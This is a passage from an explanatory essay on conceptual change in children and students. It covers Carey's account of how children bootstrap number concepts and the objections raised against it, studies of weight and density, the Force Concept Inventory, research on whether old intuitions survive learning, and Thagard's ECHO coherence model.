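### From a memorised list to a number

Carey's explanation of the last step is bootstrapping, which goes like this:

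1. The child memorises the list "one, two, three, four…" and the routine of pointing to one object per word. At this stage the words mean no more than "a, b, c, d" would.
2. Separately, the child learns what the first few words mean. They store a mental model of a single object for "one", a model of two objects for "two", and so on, and apply the word to any set that matches the model one to one.
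3. The child notices that the two uses agree. When they count a set of three, they finish on the word that they already use for such sets.
4. This prompts an analogy between the next word in the list and a set with one more object.
5. The child extends the analogy to the rest of the list, so that "five" comes to mean one more than four, "six" one more than five, and so on.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has explained how the second step could happen without a hypothesis. A child hears "one" when a single object is present and one object symbol is active in the child's mind. The word and the symbol become associated, and the pair then works as a symbol for *one*, although neither did before. Carey agrees with Shea that the child isn't choosing between hypotheses, but she says the child checks the final generalisation against further experience. Hypothesis testing may therefore play a part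 once the child has the means to state the hypothesis.

A child who understands counting up to ten has a concept of *seven* but, unlike an adult, may not realise that the numbers never end. Carey claims only that *seven* is new, because the child couldn't have defined it using the three early systems. People who grow up without a counting list, such as the Pirahã of the Amazon, show no sign of exact concepts for large numbers, which supports her view.

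### Is the new system really new?

In a commentary on Carey's précis, the psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos argued that her case for discontinuity gets weaker the more carefully she explains the steps from old concepts to new ones. They asked why, if a computable process turns the old concepts into the new ones, the same process doesn't translate between them. If it does, the child could have expressed the new concepts all along.

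Carey, in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), replied that bootstrapping constructs a language rather than translating one. Translating "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy" means saying the same thing in a language you already have. A two-year-old cannot express "there are seven crackers" in terms of object tracking, estimation or grammar, but they can take steps that will later allow them to express it.

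Carey is right that a path from old concepts to new ones need not be a translation, but sometimes it is. For example, mathematicians can define the fraction ½ as the pair of whole numbers (1, 2), with the rule that (*a*, *b*) equals (*c*, *d*) whenever *ad* = *bc*. Any statement about fractions then becomes a longer statement about whole numbers. Whether the child's path to *seven* is also a translation depends on how much logic the child starts with.

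Rey's objection concerns the same issue. He distinguishes the concepts a mind possesses, which it has the potential to use, from those that are manifest, which are available for thought now. Experiments with children reveal only the manifest ones. Rey argues that expressive power depends on everything a mind could define from its innate concepts, so bootstrapping may only make manifest what the child already possessed.

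Carey replies that in this sense everyone possesses every concept they will ever acquire, and even the strongest opponent of innate ideas would agree. Learning has to start from what the learner can already use. A bunting, for example, could learn to find north from any of a vast number of star patterns, but it doesn't have them all stored in its brain.

The logician Gottlob Frege derived arithmetic from logic plus the principle that two sets have the same number when their members pair off one to one. If infants turned out to have both the logic and this principle in usable form, Carey would give up her claim that learning to count increases expressive power. She doubts that they do, but admits that infants' logical abilities had hardly been studied when she wrote.

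Another of Rey's objections draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules. Why does someone who meets a kangaroo form the concept *kangaroo*, and not *kangadile*, which applies to kangaroos until 2040 and to crocodiles afterwards? Rips, with Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield, had raised a similar problem for counting. A child who knows the first three number words might conclude that the meanings start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. They thought a child could avoid this mistake only by already having something with the structure of the natural numbers. Carey answers that psychologists have to discover what makes people generalise as they do, but needn't justify it. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain what keeps a child who is learning to count from making the mistake.

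The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke accepts that children gain something from learning number words, but doubts that it comes from the order of the list. She proposes that a child learns that "two" applies to sets that look about two in size and also consist of one object and another. By combining estimation with object tracking, the child then discovers that adding one object at a time produces steadily larger sets. Spelke cites an experiment in which children who knew "three" learned "four", and then misapplied it to five things more often than to much larger sets, as they would if they were estimating. She also points out that people can recite a list without easy access to its order. Few Americans can say whether "stripes" or "gleaming" comes first in their national anthem without running through the words. If Spelke is right, children get new number concepts by combining old ones, much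 as Fodor supposed.

Carey had thought that children learn which number words stand for larger sets only after they understand counting, but she conceded that new evidence suggested some learn this earlier. She still held that estimation can't supply the idea of *exactly one more*, and asked why people who have no counting words or tallies never combine the two systems as Spelke describes. This is a good question for Spelke, but it only shows that some public system of symbols is needed, not that children use the list of number words in the way Carey proposes.

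### How firm are the stages?

Carey's case also depends on the stages that Give-a-Number identifies. Researchers increasingly use the task to predict other milestones, but Marchand, Lovelett and colleagues (2022) warn in *Assessing the Knower-Level Framework* that the task's reliability from one session to the next limits how strong a correlation those researchers can find.

Under the two-out-of-three rule, a child who is still learning "three" and gives the right number 60% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least two successes in three attempts. Two sessions would therefore disagree about whether the child knows "three" about 46% of the time. For a child who is right 90% of the time, they would disagree only about 5% of the time. Classifications should therefore be least stable for children who are between stages, who are also the most interesting ones for a theory of change. The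 version of the test may matter too. *Give-a-number task evaluation methods influence the observed number knowledge* reports partial confirmation that different versions, which researchers usually treat as equivalent, can classify children differently.

More seriously, passing the test may not show what Carey thought it did. She wrote that children who succeed on one test of counting succeed on all the others. But Das, Cheyette and colleagues, in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, describe work by Kathryn Davidson and others in which many children who passed Give-a-Number failed other simple questions. Some couldn't say whether six or nine is more, or whether adding one to seven makes eight or nine. These children could carry out the counting procedure without having grasped that each number word means one more than the last. If so, the leap at three and a half consists at least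 partly of mastering a procedure, and some of the understanding comes later.

### Learning to count as a search over programs

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) wrote a computer model in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* to show that something like bootstrapping could work. The model represents a child's understanding of number words as a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a word, and it represents learning as a search for the best program.

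The programs consist of simple operations called primitives. Some test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members. Others select an object from a set, remove it, combine conditions with "and", "or", "not" and "if", or move to the next word in the count list. One primitive allows recursion, meaning a program can run itself on a new input. No primitive takes a number and returns the next number.

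A "two"-knower's program returns "one" for a single object, "two" for a pair, and is undefined for anything else. The counting program returns "one" if the set has one member. Otherwise it removes an object, runs itself on the rest, and returns the word that follows that result in the count list. For three ducks, it removes two, one at a time, gets "one" for the last duck, and then moves up the list twice to reach "three".

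The model scores each program by Bayes' rule:

*P*(program | data) ∝ *P*(program) × ∏ *P*(word | set, program)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which measures how plausible the program is before any evidence. Shorter programs have a higher prior, and programs that use recursion incur a large extra penalty. The second factor measures how well the program predicts the words a child hears. The data are pairs of words and sets, and each word appears in proportion to its frequency in recorded speech to children aged 20 to 40 months. "One" is by far the most frequent.

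As the data accumulate, the best program is first a "one"-knower's, then a "two"-knower's, then a "three"-knower's, and then suddenly the counting program. The switch happens because the counting program better predicts the words for larger sets. In a typical run, the list has ten words, and the model assumes that speakers use the right word at least 75% of the time. When someone correctly calls five objects "five", the counting program gives that word a probability of 0.775. The "three"-knower's program is undefined for five objects, so it spreads probability evenly over the ten words and gives "five" a probability of 0.1. Each such example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of counting by 7.75. Sets of three or fewer don't change the odds, because both programs handle them equally well.

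The penalty for recursion in this run is a factor of e⁻²⁵, or about 1 in 72 billion. If we ignore mislabelled sets and the difference in length between the programs, the counting program's probability relative to the "three"-knower's program is about 1% after ten correct examples with larger sets, 40% after twelve and 97% after fourteen. The learner's behaviour therefore changes abruptly even though the evidence builds up at a constant rate.

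This also answers Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield. A program whose number words start again after five is longer than the counting program and makes wrong predictions for larger sets, so the model does not learn it. But when Piantadosi and colleagues trained the model on data in which six objects were called "one", it learned the repeating system instead, so the natural numbers were no more built in than the repeating system. This result depends on the choice of primitives, since a learner that found it easy to count in cycles would be much more likely to learn a repeating system by mistake.

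The model's timing is less impressive because it depends on a free parameter, the penalty for recursion. Without that penalty, the counting program takes over soon after the "one"-knower stage, which doesn't happen in children. The model also searches by making a million random changes to candidate programs, and Piantadosi and colleagues don't claim that children search this way.

Carey denies that the model bootstraps at all. It begins with explicit concepts of *one*, *two* and *three*, and knowing one number word plays no part in learning another. It also satisfies Fodor's first two premises, since it tests hypotheses that are logical combinations of what it started with.

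She contrasts it with Alex, an African grey parrot whom the psychologist Irene Pepperberg trained for over 30 years. Alex could use the words "one" to "six" for sets of objects. He then learned names for the numerals 7 and 8, and learned that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Although nobody had shown him sets of seven or eight objects with those names, he labelled such sets correctly more often than chance and got 11 of 12 questions right in a comprehension test. The model can't learn a word's meaning this way, because it needs examples of larger sets with their words before it adopts the counting program. However, Alex is only one bird, and he also fits Carey's account imperfectly because he had never memorised a count list.

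Das and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra practice at counting small sets helped children make the leap sooner. In the 2012 model, this practice would not help a "three"-knower, because it doesn't favour counting over what the child already believes. Carey's analogy easily explains this result, because practice gives the child more chances to notice that the next word goes with one more object. Das and colleagues built a model on this idea, in which the analogy stands out only after two matching steps, from one to two and from two to three. This would explain why children don't make the leap as "two"-knowers.

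### Expressible in principle and reachable in practice

A concept is expressible in principle if a mind could state it by combining concepts it already has. It is reachable in practice if the mind would actually arrive at it, given its evidence, memory and time. A mind may never reach a concept it can express. The counting program uses only six of the model's fifteen primitives, but those fifteen can form over 11 million sequences of length six and about 130 trillion of length twelve, though many make no sense as programs. A learner in the model who heard only "one", "two" and "three" would never adopt the counting program, even though it was expressible from the start.

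On this view, Fodor and Carey could both be right about the model. What the learner can think changes a great deal, although nothing becomes expressible that wasn't before. Rey suggested a similar compromise, in which bootstrapping is one way for concepts a mind already possesses to become manifest, and feared that neither side would like it. Carey doesn't, because she thinks expressive power makes sense only for concepts a mind can use.

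The distinction explains why learning can be slow and sudden even if Fodor is right about expressive power. Whether he is right depends on what children start with. If a two-year-old can already use recursion and has an exact concept of *one*, then *seven* was already expressible and only hard to reach. If the child has to acquire these too, the same question arises about them.

Das and colleagues try to avoid this problem by separating the early number systems, which are easy to use but limited, from a general ability to define new kinds of symbols. That ability is unlimited, but it is hard to use until the learner has something like the count list as a guide. This is a plausible account of what makes a concept reachable. But the general ability is present from the beginning, and the program searches among 75 candidate systems that its designers specified, so the work doesn't show that a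 previously inexpressible concept became expressible.

*Kangaroo* may be a better counterexample to Fodor than *seven*. An infant with enough logic could perhaps define *seven*. But if Carey is right that *kangaroo* refers to whatever kind of animal the learner met, no combination of earlier concepts would amount to it. A defender of Fodor could say that meeting the animal only triggers an innate concept, but would then have to explain why a bunting doesn't also have an innate concept for every patch of sky it might have learned to treat as north.

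## How is conceptual change detected in children and students?

A child can pass the Give-a-Number task without fully understanding what counting means. Any single task has this weakness, because there is usually more than one way to get it right. Psychologists therefore often give each child several tasks that require the same concept and check whether the answers are consistent. They also interview children at length or observe them repeatedly while they learn. Physics teachers mostly use multiple-choice tests, which reveal less about each student but are practical to give to thousands.

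### Weight and density

One of the most thorough sets of tasks concerns weight and density. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, asked whether children begin with a single concept that later splits into these two. The paper uses "density" to mean only heaviness for size, so a steel nail is denser than a log even though the log weighs more.

Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder found that some children think popcorn gets heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. A child who says this might have a single concept that combines size and weight, as Piaget and Inhelder sometimes concluded, but might also have both concepts and believe that bigger things always weigh more, or have no concept of weight at all. Smith and colleagues worked out how to tell these cases apart. A child with one concept in place of the adult's two should never apply either component systematically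 on its own, and should sometimes switch between them when judging the same thing. A child who lacks one of the concepts should show no sign of it on any task.

The first experiment tested whether children distinguish size from weight. Seventy-eight children aged 3 to 9 predicted which of eight cubes would fit into a box and which would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse. Some cubes were large and light and others small and heavy, so a child who didn't distinguish size from weight should have made errors on these. The children made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. They made more errors about the bridge, but their error rate there was slightly lower for the cubes whose size and weight conflicted (10%) than for the others (14%). So even the youngest children seemed to distinguish weight from size, contrary to what Piaget and Inhelder had suggested.

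To test the concept of density, the experimenters first taught each child that steel is heavier than aluminium by comparing pieces of the same size. The child then sorted ten blocks, all covered in yellow paper, into a steel family and an aluminium family. The smallest steel block weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium block 300 grams, so a child who went by weight alone would put some blocks in the wrong family. In another task, the child held a small steel block and a heavier aluminium one and said which was steel. In a third, the child compared cylinders of brass, aluminium and wood and said whether one was made of "a heavier kind of stuff".

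Among the 3- and 4-year-olds, 61% sorted the blocks purely by weight. Among the 5- to 7-year-olds, the most common result was a mixture of sorting by weight and by density. For example, a child might recognise the smallest steel block as steel, which meant allowing for its size, but then put the largest aluminium block with the steel because it was heavy. Half of the 8- and 9-year-olds sorted by density.

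Smith and colleagues then looked at each child's answers across all three density tasks. Half of the 3- and 4-year-olds gave no sign of considering heaviness for size. Fifteen of the eighteen 5-year-olds gave answers that fit a single concept combining weight and density, as did nine of the twelve children aged 6 to 7, but only four of the twelve aged 8 to 9. The other eight in the oldest group distinguished density from weight. This suggests that children at first have no concept of density, then mix it up with weight, and finally separate the two.

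The mixed answers were not just guesses. When these children sorted a tricky block correctly, they had last handled a block of similar size but the other metal an average of 1.8 blocks earlier. When they got it wrong, the average was 3.1 blocks. A recent comparison apparently made heaviness for size more noticeable, but it did not help children who sorted only by weight.

The evidence is weaker in the other direction. If weight and density are one concept, density should also affect judgements of weight, and a child should sometimes call the denser of two cylinders heavier when it is lighter. Only 11 of the 78 children showed this pattern. Smith and colleagues explain that holding two objects draws attention to their weight, and seven of the eight children who showed the mixture in both directions had done a density task earlier in the same session. The explanation is plausible, but they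 offered it after seeing the results.

The best support comes from interviews with some of the same children, because related ideas changed at about the same ages. Three-quarters of the 4- to 6-year-olds said a piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, often because they couldn't feel any weight. Three-quarters of the 8- and 9-year-olds said it weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. The experimenters also cut a lump of clay and a lighter lump of playdough in half again and again. Half of the oldest children said the clay would always weigh more than the playdough, but none of the 4-year-olds did. These changes fit together because density can be a property of a material only if every bit of the material has weight.

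However, Smith and colleagues tested each child at only one age, so they inferred the change from differences between age groups rather than observing it in any one child. The groups were small, and all the children over 5 went to the same private school.

Kloos, Fisher and Van Orden (2010), in *Situated Naïve Physics*, doubt that such tasks reveal a stable concept. They asked 58 children and 21 adults whether cubes would sink or float, showing the cubes one at a time and also in pairs where the denser cube was never the heavier one. Participants were right about 75% of the single cubes but only 66% of the same cubes in pairs. In another experiment, 4- and 5-year-olds judged 72% of pairs correctly when weight was a reliable guide to density, and 46% when it was not. Kloos and colleagues conclude that performance depends on which properties a task makes noticeable, and that there is no point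 in asking what a child really knows.

Adults also did worse with pairs, which is good evidence that someone can fail such a task and still have the concept of density. But Smith and colleagues could accept most of these results. The children in their own study made almost twice as many errors comparing two blocks as sorting the same blocks one by one, and the researchers expected a child with a single concept to be easily swayed by the situation. A child also doesn't need the concept of density to predict what floats. It may be enough to notice that some things feel heavy for their size, without thinking of this as a property of steel or wood. The questions about Styrofoam and tiny pieces of clay are more revealing, because the children had to give reasons.

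### Interviews

In a typical interview, a researcher asks prepared questions and follows up on the answers. Researchers infer conceptual change when the child uses a new kind of explanation for many questions, including ones no teacher has covered.

TERC, an education research organisation in Massachusetts, asked American third-graders whether a piece of clay could be too small to see and, if so, whether it would take up space or have weight. Over half said that such a piece could not exist or would have neither size nor weight. Another 40% said it would have one but not the other, and only 7% said it would have both. Third-graders are usually 8 or 9. Most children of that age in the 1985 study said that everything weighs something, but they may have meant everything they could see. TERC's *Conceptions of Treatment Students on the Grade 3 Pre-Interview* also reports that a concept of density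 separate from weight was almost absent at the start of the year. The different samples may explain part of the contrast with the 1985 study, but explaining density is also harder than sorting blocks by it.

TERC's *Matter and Materials* describes another of these interviews, in which children sorted fourteen cards with words such as "ice", "air", "smoke", "shadow" and "dream" into matter and not matter. Early in third grade, almost none of them put all the solids, liquids and gases in the matter group and left out the shadows and dreams. The card for air alone would reveal little, since a child may have heard that air is matter. Interviewers can work out what the child means by "matter" from the pattern over all the cards and the child's reasons.

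In 1992, the psychologists Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer published an interview study of children's ideas about the Earth's shape. Most children have heard that the Earth is round, so the researchers asked 60 American schoolchildren questions that a memorised fact would not answer, such as where you would end up if you walked in a straight line for many days. They could match each of 49 children to a single model of the Earth. Of these, 23 described a sphere, 12 described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it, and 8 thought there were two Earths, a flat one that we live on and a round one in the sky.

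Özdemir and Clark (2007), in *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories*, report how Vosniadou and Brewer explained children's odder models of the Earth. The children assumed that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall, then tried to reconcile these assumptions with what adults had told them. A hollow Earth is a sensible solution because it is round and nobody falls off.

But the children may have made up some of the models during the interview, since few people have thought about the edge of the Earth before someone asks. When Schoultz, Säljö and Wyndhamn (2001) interviewed children with a globe in front of them, hardly any said the Earth was flat or hollow. The globe may have helped them understand the questions or given them the answers.

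An interview can also change what a child thinks. Carey describes a teaching method that starts with a question about the weight of half a grain of rice, then half of that, and so on. Most students agree that the weight eventually reaches zero. The teacher then asks how a pile that weighs 2 grams can consist of pieces that weigh nothing. TERC's question about invisible clay is much like these questions, so a child who is close to changing their mind may do so during the interview.

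### Observing children while they learn

In Robert Siegler's microgenetic method, researchers choose children who are likely to learn something soon and observe them often enough to catch the change as it happens. They then analyse the answers one by one to see what came just before a child's first new answer and whether the child kept to that answer afterwards.

In 1998, Siegler and Elsbeth Stern used the method with 31 German second-graders, who solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 over several sessions. A child who realises that adding and subtracting the same number cancel out can use this as a shortcut and answer without calculating. The experimenters timed the children on each problem, and the children then explained how they had solved it. Answers tended to take either a few seconds or much longer, so a very quick answer suggested that the child had used the shortcut. Nearly 90% of the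 children gave such quick answers before they first reported using the shortcut, while still saying they had added and subtracted as usual.

This suggests that interviews can date a change too late, because children may act on an insight before they can describe it. Alternatively, the children might have known what they were doing but thought the experimenter wanted to hear about proper arithmetic. In either case, researchers who relied on explanations alone would have missed the children's insight.

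Siegler has also repeatedly found that children keep using an old method for some time after discovering a better one, much as Posner and colleagues expected of science students. A single test during this period could show the child using either method.

The shortcut is a modest discovery. The children already had the concepts of adding and subtracting, so Carey would probably call it enrichment. A change like the separation of weight and density is much harder to follow this way, because it takes years, and questioning children frequently for that long would amount to teaching them.

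### The Force Concept Inventory

University teachers with hundreds of students can't interview them all, so many use a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers express ideas that students commonly hold. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, a test of Newtonian mechanics that David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. The current version has 30 questions with five options each.

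The test includes the example of a ball thrown straight up. As diSessa explains, a physicist needs only one force to describe what happens after the throw. Gravity slows the ball, brings it to a stop at the top and then speeds it up on the way down. Many students think that the hand also gives the ball an upward force, which gradually runs out. The test offers both answers. Choosing the fading force before a course and gravity alone afterwards counts as a sign of conceptual change. The test requires very little calculation, so students can't do well just by remembering formulas.

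Teachers usually give the test at the beginning and end of a course, and compare the class averages using the normalised gain:

*g* = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Here "pre" and "post" are the class's average percentage scores before and after the course, and *g* is the fraction of the possible improvement that the class achieved. If the average rises from 40% to 70%, the class has gained 30 of the 60 points available, so *g* = 30/60 = 0.5. A class that rises from 80% to 90% also has a *g* of 0.5, although it improved by only 10 points.

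The physicist Richard Hake used this measure in 1998 to compare 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students in total. The average gain was 0.23 in the 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures, standard problems and step-by-step lab exercises. It was 0.48 in the 48 courses where students regularly worked through conceptual questions and got immediate feedback from teachers or classmates. Of these 48 courses, 41 reached a gain of at least 0.3, which none of the lecture-based courses did.

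Hake didn't assign students or teachers to methods at random. Much of the data came from teachers who responded to his requests, and those with disappointing results may have been less willing to share them. But the gap is so large, and so consistent across the traditional courses, that this bias probably doesn't explain all of it.

A rise from 40% to 70% means nine more correct answers out of 30, but the score doesn't show whether the students got them from a coherent model. A student might learn what happens to a ball in the air and still think that a truck pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back when they collide. Chi's students could similarly know many facts about the circulation and still have the wrong model of it.

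Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller raised this problem in 1995 in *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?* If the test measures one concept, students who get one question right should also tend to get the others right. Huffman and Heller looked for such correlations in the answers of 145 high-school students and 750 university students, and found only loosely related groups of questions. They concluded that the test mostly measures bits and pieces of knowledge about force rather than a single concept.

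Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun replied that students who don't yet have the Newtonian concept can't be expected to answer as if they did. On their view, correct answers should form a coherent pattern only among students who already think in Newtonian terms, and the total score shows how close a student is to doing so. Later analyses partly support both sides. Scott, Schumayer and Gray (2012) found that one general factor explained much of the pattern in the answers of more than 2,000 students, though a model with five factors fitted better. So a high score is reasonable evidence of the Newtonian concept, but a middling score could come from many different sets of ideas.

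### Theories or pieces?

This leaves open how students think before they understand Newton. According to Özdemir and Clark, many researchers hold that children have something like theories. Children can't state or test these theories as scientists do, but each one shapes how a child understands a range of situations. Carey, Chi and Vosniadou hold versions of this view. Other researchers think untaught knowledge consists of many loosely connected elements, and that different situations bring different elements to mind.

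diSessa's version of the second view is the best known. His elements include what he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims, which are simple expectations abstracted from experience. One example is that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. This is correct for a candle, and it leads many people to say that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. Someone who says this needn't have a theory of the seasons. They may have put the answer together on the spot from an expectation that works well elsewhere.

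The two views make different predictions about consistency. A child with a theory of force should express the same idea in many situations, while a child with a collection of pieces should give different kinds of answers as the situation changes. Ioannides and Vosniadou (2002) tested this by interviewing 105 Greek children, from kindergarten to ninth grade, about drawings of objects such as stones at rest or in motion. Some children treated force as something inside large or heavy objects. Others thought that an object acquires force when it moves, or that force is a push or a pull. Ioannides and Vosniadou could assign 88.6% of the children to one of a small number of meanings, and concluded that children's ideas of force are coherent.

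diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, repeated part of this study with American students and found much less consistency. They also argued that "coherence" and "fragmentation" are not well defined. One thing a researcher has to specify is the range of situations in which a concept applies. A child who uses one meaning of force for all stones and another for people who push things is consistent within each group of questions but not across both.

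Researchers might disagree because they code answers differently. Suppose a student answers ten questions about force, and each answer independently has an 80% chance of fitting one particular meaning. If the researcher calls the student consistent only when all ten answers fit, the student has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of being called consistent. If the researcher allows two exceptions, the chance rises to about 68%. A class of such students would seem fragmented under the first rule and coherent under the second. The number of meanings the researcher recognises also matters, because a longer list will match more sets of answers, including random ones.

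Clark's research group applied the coding schemes of both studies to interviews with 201 students from the United States, the Philippines, Turkey, China and Mexico. The differences between the schemes seemed unlikely to explain the conflicting results. Differences between the students were a more promising explanation, since the group had found differences between every city and country in its earlier studies. In *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, Clark (2014) then compared students from two Turkish cities and found that they differed by grade and academic subject but not by city.

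There may be no general answer to whether children have theories of force. The everyday word for force varies in meaning between languages, and schools teach the concept at different ages and in different ways, so some groups of children may well be more consistent than others. This also makes it risky to generalize about children from one sample.

The weight and density study is open to a similar dispute. A defender of knowledge in pieces could say that the 5-year-olds had two expectations, one about heavy things and another about things that are heavy for their size, and that different blocks brought different ones to mind. This would explain the mixed sorting just as well as a single concept does. It doesn't so easily explain why children began to distinguish density at about the same age as they began to believe that everything has weight. But with so few children in each age group, the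 link could also reflect a general improvement in reasoning.

### Does the old concept disappear?

A correct answer on a test doesn't show that a student has lost the ideas behind earlier wrong answers. diSessa (2002) regards the view that a naive concept develops into an expert one as vastly oversimplified. Among other things, that view suggests that the naive concept is gone once the student has the expert one.

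Psychologists have looked for traces of old ideas by asking adults to answer quickly. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel published the best-known study of this kind in 2012. According to Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements as true or false. A young child and a scientist would agree on some of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". If learning astronomy erases the childhood theory, both kinds should be about equally easy, but if the old theory survives, it should make people slower and less accurate on the second kind.

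*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), a conference paper on an earlier sample of 65 students, reports results for ten subject areas, including matter, evolution and heat. The students correctly judged about 84% of the statements on which science and intuition agree, but only 63% of those on which they conflict. They also took about a third of a second longer, on average, to judge the conflicting statements. The delay ranged from a tenth of a second for inheritance to six-tenths for fractions, where students had to reject statements such as "1/17 is greater than 1/9".

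Some of these students may never have learned the science. In evolution and mechanics, they judged only about half of the conflicting statements correctly, which is no better than guessing. Shtulman and Valcarcel found similar delays when they excluded wrong answers, but that doesn't exclude lucky guesses. The results for fractions and physiology are better evidence of coexistence, because students judged over 70% of the conflicting statements correctly and the delays were still large.

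Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The students took 0.36 seconds longer on the inconsistent statements than on the consistent ones, and the older adults took 0.69 seconds longer. Some of this difference comes from general slowing with age, since the older adults were also about a quarter slower on the consistent statements. But the conflict between science and intuition had clearly not faded over 40 years or more.

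Ten of the older adults were science professors. They were more accurate than the other older adults but still took 0.46 seconds longer on the conflicting statements than on the rest. The delay was 0.72 seconds for the non-professors, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only ten scientists, the study could easily have missed a real reduction. The professors' fields ranged from geology to psychology, and most of the statements were outside their own subject. An earlier study by Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill came closer to testing experts in their own subject, and found that biology professors took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals as living things. But a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may seldom think about whether plants are alive.

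A delay could have causes other than a surviving theory. Shtulman and Harrington consider whether the conflict is only between isolated beliefs, as diSessa's view would suggest. They reply that the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every subject area, and that scientists' beliefs are hardly fragmented. The first point doesn't rule out isolated beliefs, because someone could hold five separate misconceptions about heat. The second shows that scientists have a coherent theory of heat, but their leftover intuitions could still be fragmented.

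Another possibility is that the conflicting statements are about less typical cases. People take longer to agree that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, but nobody concludes that they still have an older theory in which penguins aren't birds. Air may likewise be an untypical example of matter, even for someone whose only concept of matter is the scientific one. Typicality can't easily explain why people were also slow to reject false statements such as "The sun is alive". But some of the false statements are debatable. The experimenters counted "Fire is composed of matter" as false, although a flame consists largely of hot gas and glowing soot, so someone who knows physics might hesitate to reject it.

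Brain imaging is another source of evidence. In a 2014 study, Steve Masson and others showed pictures of electric circuits to 11 people with university training in physics and 12 without. Some showed a bulb lit by a single wire from a battery, which is impossible but looks right to many beginners. When judging these pictures, the trained group had more activity than the untrained group in brain areas associated with inhibition, the suppression of an unwanted response. Geneviève Allaire-Duquette and others (2021) scanned 25 scientists with doctorates in physics. They were slower and less accurate when judging naive ideas than similar control statements, and parts of their frontal lobes were more active.

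The usual interpretation is that experts have to suppress an old idea that is still present. However, the same brain areas are active in many kinds of difficult or conflicting decisions, so their activity doesn't show what a person is suppressing, or whether they are suppressing anything. Physicists also know common misconceptions from teaching and marking exams, so they may pause because they recognise a typical mistake, without being tempted to make it.

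Studies of people with Alzheimer's disease are harder to explain in this way, because the patients had plenty of time to answer and no reason to suspect a trick. Shtulman and Harrington describe research by Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon in which patients often gave movement as a requirement for life. Like young children, they judged the sun and the wind to be alive but not flowers and trees, mistakes that healthy people of the same age rarely made. The patients may have had the old concept of life all along, or they may have formed it again after losing the later one, since moving things still look alive. Everyday experience could also sustain such ideas in healthy adults, who talk about sunrise and warm coats and see the sun appear to move.

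If old concepts do survive, individual learning differs from the history of science. Physicists gave up the Florentines' "degree of heat", but a student who learns to distinguish heat from temperature may still fall back on the old concept when in a hurry.

Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, gave a similar task to 142 children aged 5 to 12. Children who were better at questioning their first answer to trick questions also did better on this task. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried to reduce the conflict in college students, using statements about life and matter. In one experiment with 100 students, some saw scientific images between the statements, such as force diagrams before statements about weight, while others saw everyday images such as dumbbells. In another,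 138 students took a short tutorial that corrected common misconceptions. Both the scientific images and the tutorial made students more accurate on statements where science and intuition conflict, but neither made them faster.

Shtulman and Young infer that people can learn to prefer the scientific answer but not to avoid the conflict. We would expect this if the old concept were still there, but people would also still respond slowly to atypical examples after a tutorial. A better test would compare how scientists who use the relevant concepts every day respond to the conflicting statements and to equally unusual facts about which children have no prior ideas.

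## How can the reorganisation of a conceptual system be modelled?

Tests on children and students can show that many answers change at about the same age, but not what happens in a conceptual system to make them change together. To model this formally, a researcher must decide what a conceptual system consists of, what triggers a change, and how the later system follows from the earlier one. Some models treat the system as a network that settles into a new state, and others as a set of links that change according to logical rules. Several models from 2026 instead measure how badly an existing framework fits, using scientific data, the activations of a neural network or the published literature of a field.

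### Explanatory coherence and the end of phlogiston

For much of the eighteenth century, most chemists thought that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. By the end of the century, most had accepted Antoine Lavoisier's view that burning materials take up oxygen from the air. In 1989 Thagard published a computer program, ECHO, that models how someone might choose between two such theories.

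The program uses a network in which each node stands for a hypothesis or a piece of evidence. A node's activation, from −1 to 1, represents how far the person accepts or rejects the statement. (Activations in a trained neural network have no such fixed meaning.) Positive links join a hypothesis to the evidence it explains, and join hypotheses that explain something together. Negative links join statements that contradict each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker each of its links, which favours simple theories. Evidence nodes also get some activation from a special node fixed at 1, because people have some reason to believe observations even if no one can explain them.

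The program then updates all the nodes again and again until they stop changing. A node's net input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. If the net input is positive, the new activation is

*a*′ = *a*(1 − *d*) + net × (1 − *a*)

where *d* is a small rate of decay. If the net input is negative, (*a* + 1) replaces (1 − *a*), which keeps the activation above −1.

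For example, suppose two contradictory hypotheses both start with an activation of 0.2, and one explains three pieces of evidence while the other explains one. Let the evidence have an activation of 0.5, the positive links a weight of 0.04, the negative link a weight of −0.06, and *d* be 0.05. The better hypothesis has a net input of 3 × 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.048, so it rises to 0.228. The other has a net input of 0.008 and falls to 0.196. If the evidence stayed at 0.5, the two hypotheses would settle at about 0.60 and −0.24.

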